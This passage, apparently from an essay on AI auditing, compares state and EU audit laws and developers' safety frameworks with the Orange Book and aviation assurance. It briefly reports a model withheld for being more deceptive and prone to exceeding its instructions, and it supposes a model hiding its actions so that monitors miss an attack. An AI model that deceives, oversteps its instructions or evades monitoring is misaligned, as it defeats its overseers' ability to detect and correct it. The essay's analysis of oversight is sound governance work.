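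In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing, CIO Dive reported. One covers how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. A version of the register bill from before it passed, summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, required auditors to enrol, banned conflicts of interest and let people report misconduct. Even if a register excludes bad auditors, it does not require developers to hire a good one.

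The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Scheme | Who sets the criteria | Who pays the evaluator | What follows from failure |
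|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | US government | US government | A lower grade or none, but the product can stay on sale |
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI | OpenAI, as employer | The run stops or does not start |
| White House accord | Companies, within broad commitments | Presumably the company | No legal penalty |
| Illinois audits | The law sets the topics and the developer writes the framework | The developer | A published summary and possible fines |
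| California's register | The state, for auditors' conduct | Presumably the client | Depends on the law or contract behind the audit |
| EU AI Act | EU law, with much of the detail in developers' own frameworks | The Commission, for evaluations it orders | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal |

### Keeping up with new models

Blacker, the Pentagon's network security system, spent five years in evaluation. The lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, has changed hands after a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, it would change about 37 times during an evaluation as long as Blacker's. Blacker's evaluation was slow even by Orange Book standards, but the lead would still change about twice during Apollo's four months.

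Illinois partly avoids this problem by having auditors examine a company's procedures, such as those for testing models and responding to alerts. These procedures probably change more slowly than the models, so an annual audit can still be useful after the company has replaced its model. But the audit gives much less information about any particular model.

Developers can also build the safety case during training, as OpenAI proposes, instead of sending a finished product to evaluators. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommended this continuous approach because engineers saw traditional assurance as slow, costly and an obstacle to innovation. The approach resembles the seL4 group's practice of rechecking its proofs after every change, except that a computer cannot recheck most of the arguments in a safety case.

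Customers also need to know which model the evaluators examined. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) points out that no outsider can confirm that the audited system is the one in use. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, whose components have hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. An auditor could record the hash of a model's weights in the same way. But customers who use the model over the internet never receive the weights, so they would have to trust the developer, or an inspector with access to its servers, to check the hash.

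### Criteria that developers can revise

Manufacturers could not relax the Orange Book, which the government wrote in 1983 and reissued in 1985. Evaluators tended to demand more over time, a trend known as criteria creep. AI developers, by contrast, can revise their own criteria. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that companies may update their policies as they learn more about the risks and refine their tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, also provides for updates as its processes and the rules change.

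Developers need to make some revisions to their safety frameworks. The Orange Book aged badly once offices moved to networks, and AI is changing faster. But a developer that misses its own threshold can also loosen it, and an auditor who only checks compliance would then correctly report that the developer had followed its framework. The certificate for Windows 2000 had the same weakness, because evaluators tested the product against a document written for Microsoft. Illinois makes developers publish their frameworks, so outsiders can at least see what changed. Auditors could do more if they had to judge each decision by the version of the framework in force at the time and report every threshold the developer had loosened.

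Shared criteria would make it harder for one company to lower the standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI's leaders also proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the limits could change as confidence in safety methods grew. The proposal does not settle how the limits would be enforced.

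OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them. Orange Book evaluators could at least examine the same system as the manufacturer.

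### Whether the law creates demand

Honeywell's customers could ignore SCOMP's A1 grade and buy a cheaper system. The Illinois law removes this one cause of the Orange Book's failure by requiring large developers to buy an audit whether or not their customers care. The "C2 by '92" policy suggests that most developers will do what the law requires and few will do more, since most large manufacturers obtained the grade the government required and few went further.

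The law creates demand for audits, which is easier than creating demand for safe models. A developer that wants only to comply will look for an undemanding auditor, as vendors could under the Common Criteria, where they paid the laboratories that evaluated their products. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses whom to hire the next year. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for frontier AI. OpenAI says the norms for embedded assessments are not yet standardised.

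The fines are small for these companies. OpenAI considered paying over $5 billion for Goodfire, one of its four outside evaluators, according to a report cited by thezvi. The highest Illinois fine for a single violation is 0.06 percent of that sum. A damaging audit summary might cost a developer more if customers, insurers or courts took notice, but Orange Book grades also mattered only if people paid attention to them. The EU's powers address weak demand for assurance better, because the Commission can take a model off the market even if customers want it.

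A developer can withhold a model without being legally required to, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model was more deceptive than the previous one and tended to exceed its instructions. However, the company made that decision a few weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, when skipping a version was easier. The decision would have been harder if a rival had been about to overtake OpenAI, and an outside rule would be most useful in that situation.

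### What an audit can do without a proof

Aviation is the best evidence that audits can work without proofs. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Engineers verified these systems mainly through code reviews, automated analysis and testing, with very little formal verification. The accidents came from bad requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Proving that the software met those requirements would not have prevented the crashes, but a reviewer might have done so by asking what happens when the sensor fails.

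An AI auditor can ask equally practical questions. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to pause training if nobody answers a priority alert within 15 minutes. The auditor takes 200 of these alerts from a log that staff cannot alter and finds 12 that nobody answered in time. If training continued after even one of them, the developer broke its promise, and the auditor can establish this without knowing how the model works. Such audits would catch careless developers and make lying riskier.

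David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned in 2026, doubts that rules are enough. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks AI companies need the culture of a nuclear power plant, with backup systems that prevent one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. An audit can help by checking that the backups exist and that staff test them.

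But aviation's record rests on decades of experience with designs that engineers understood, and auditors of AI have neither. The auditor in the example can check how staff responded to 200 alerts, but the log contains no entry for an attack that the monitor missed. If a model learns to hide its actions, staff may have answered every recorded alert promptly and still missed an attack. The developer then needs a safeguard that works even when nobody notices the attack, such as a verified gate that address lookups can't bypass.
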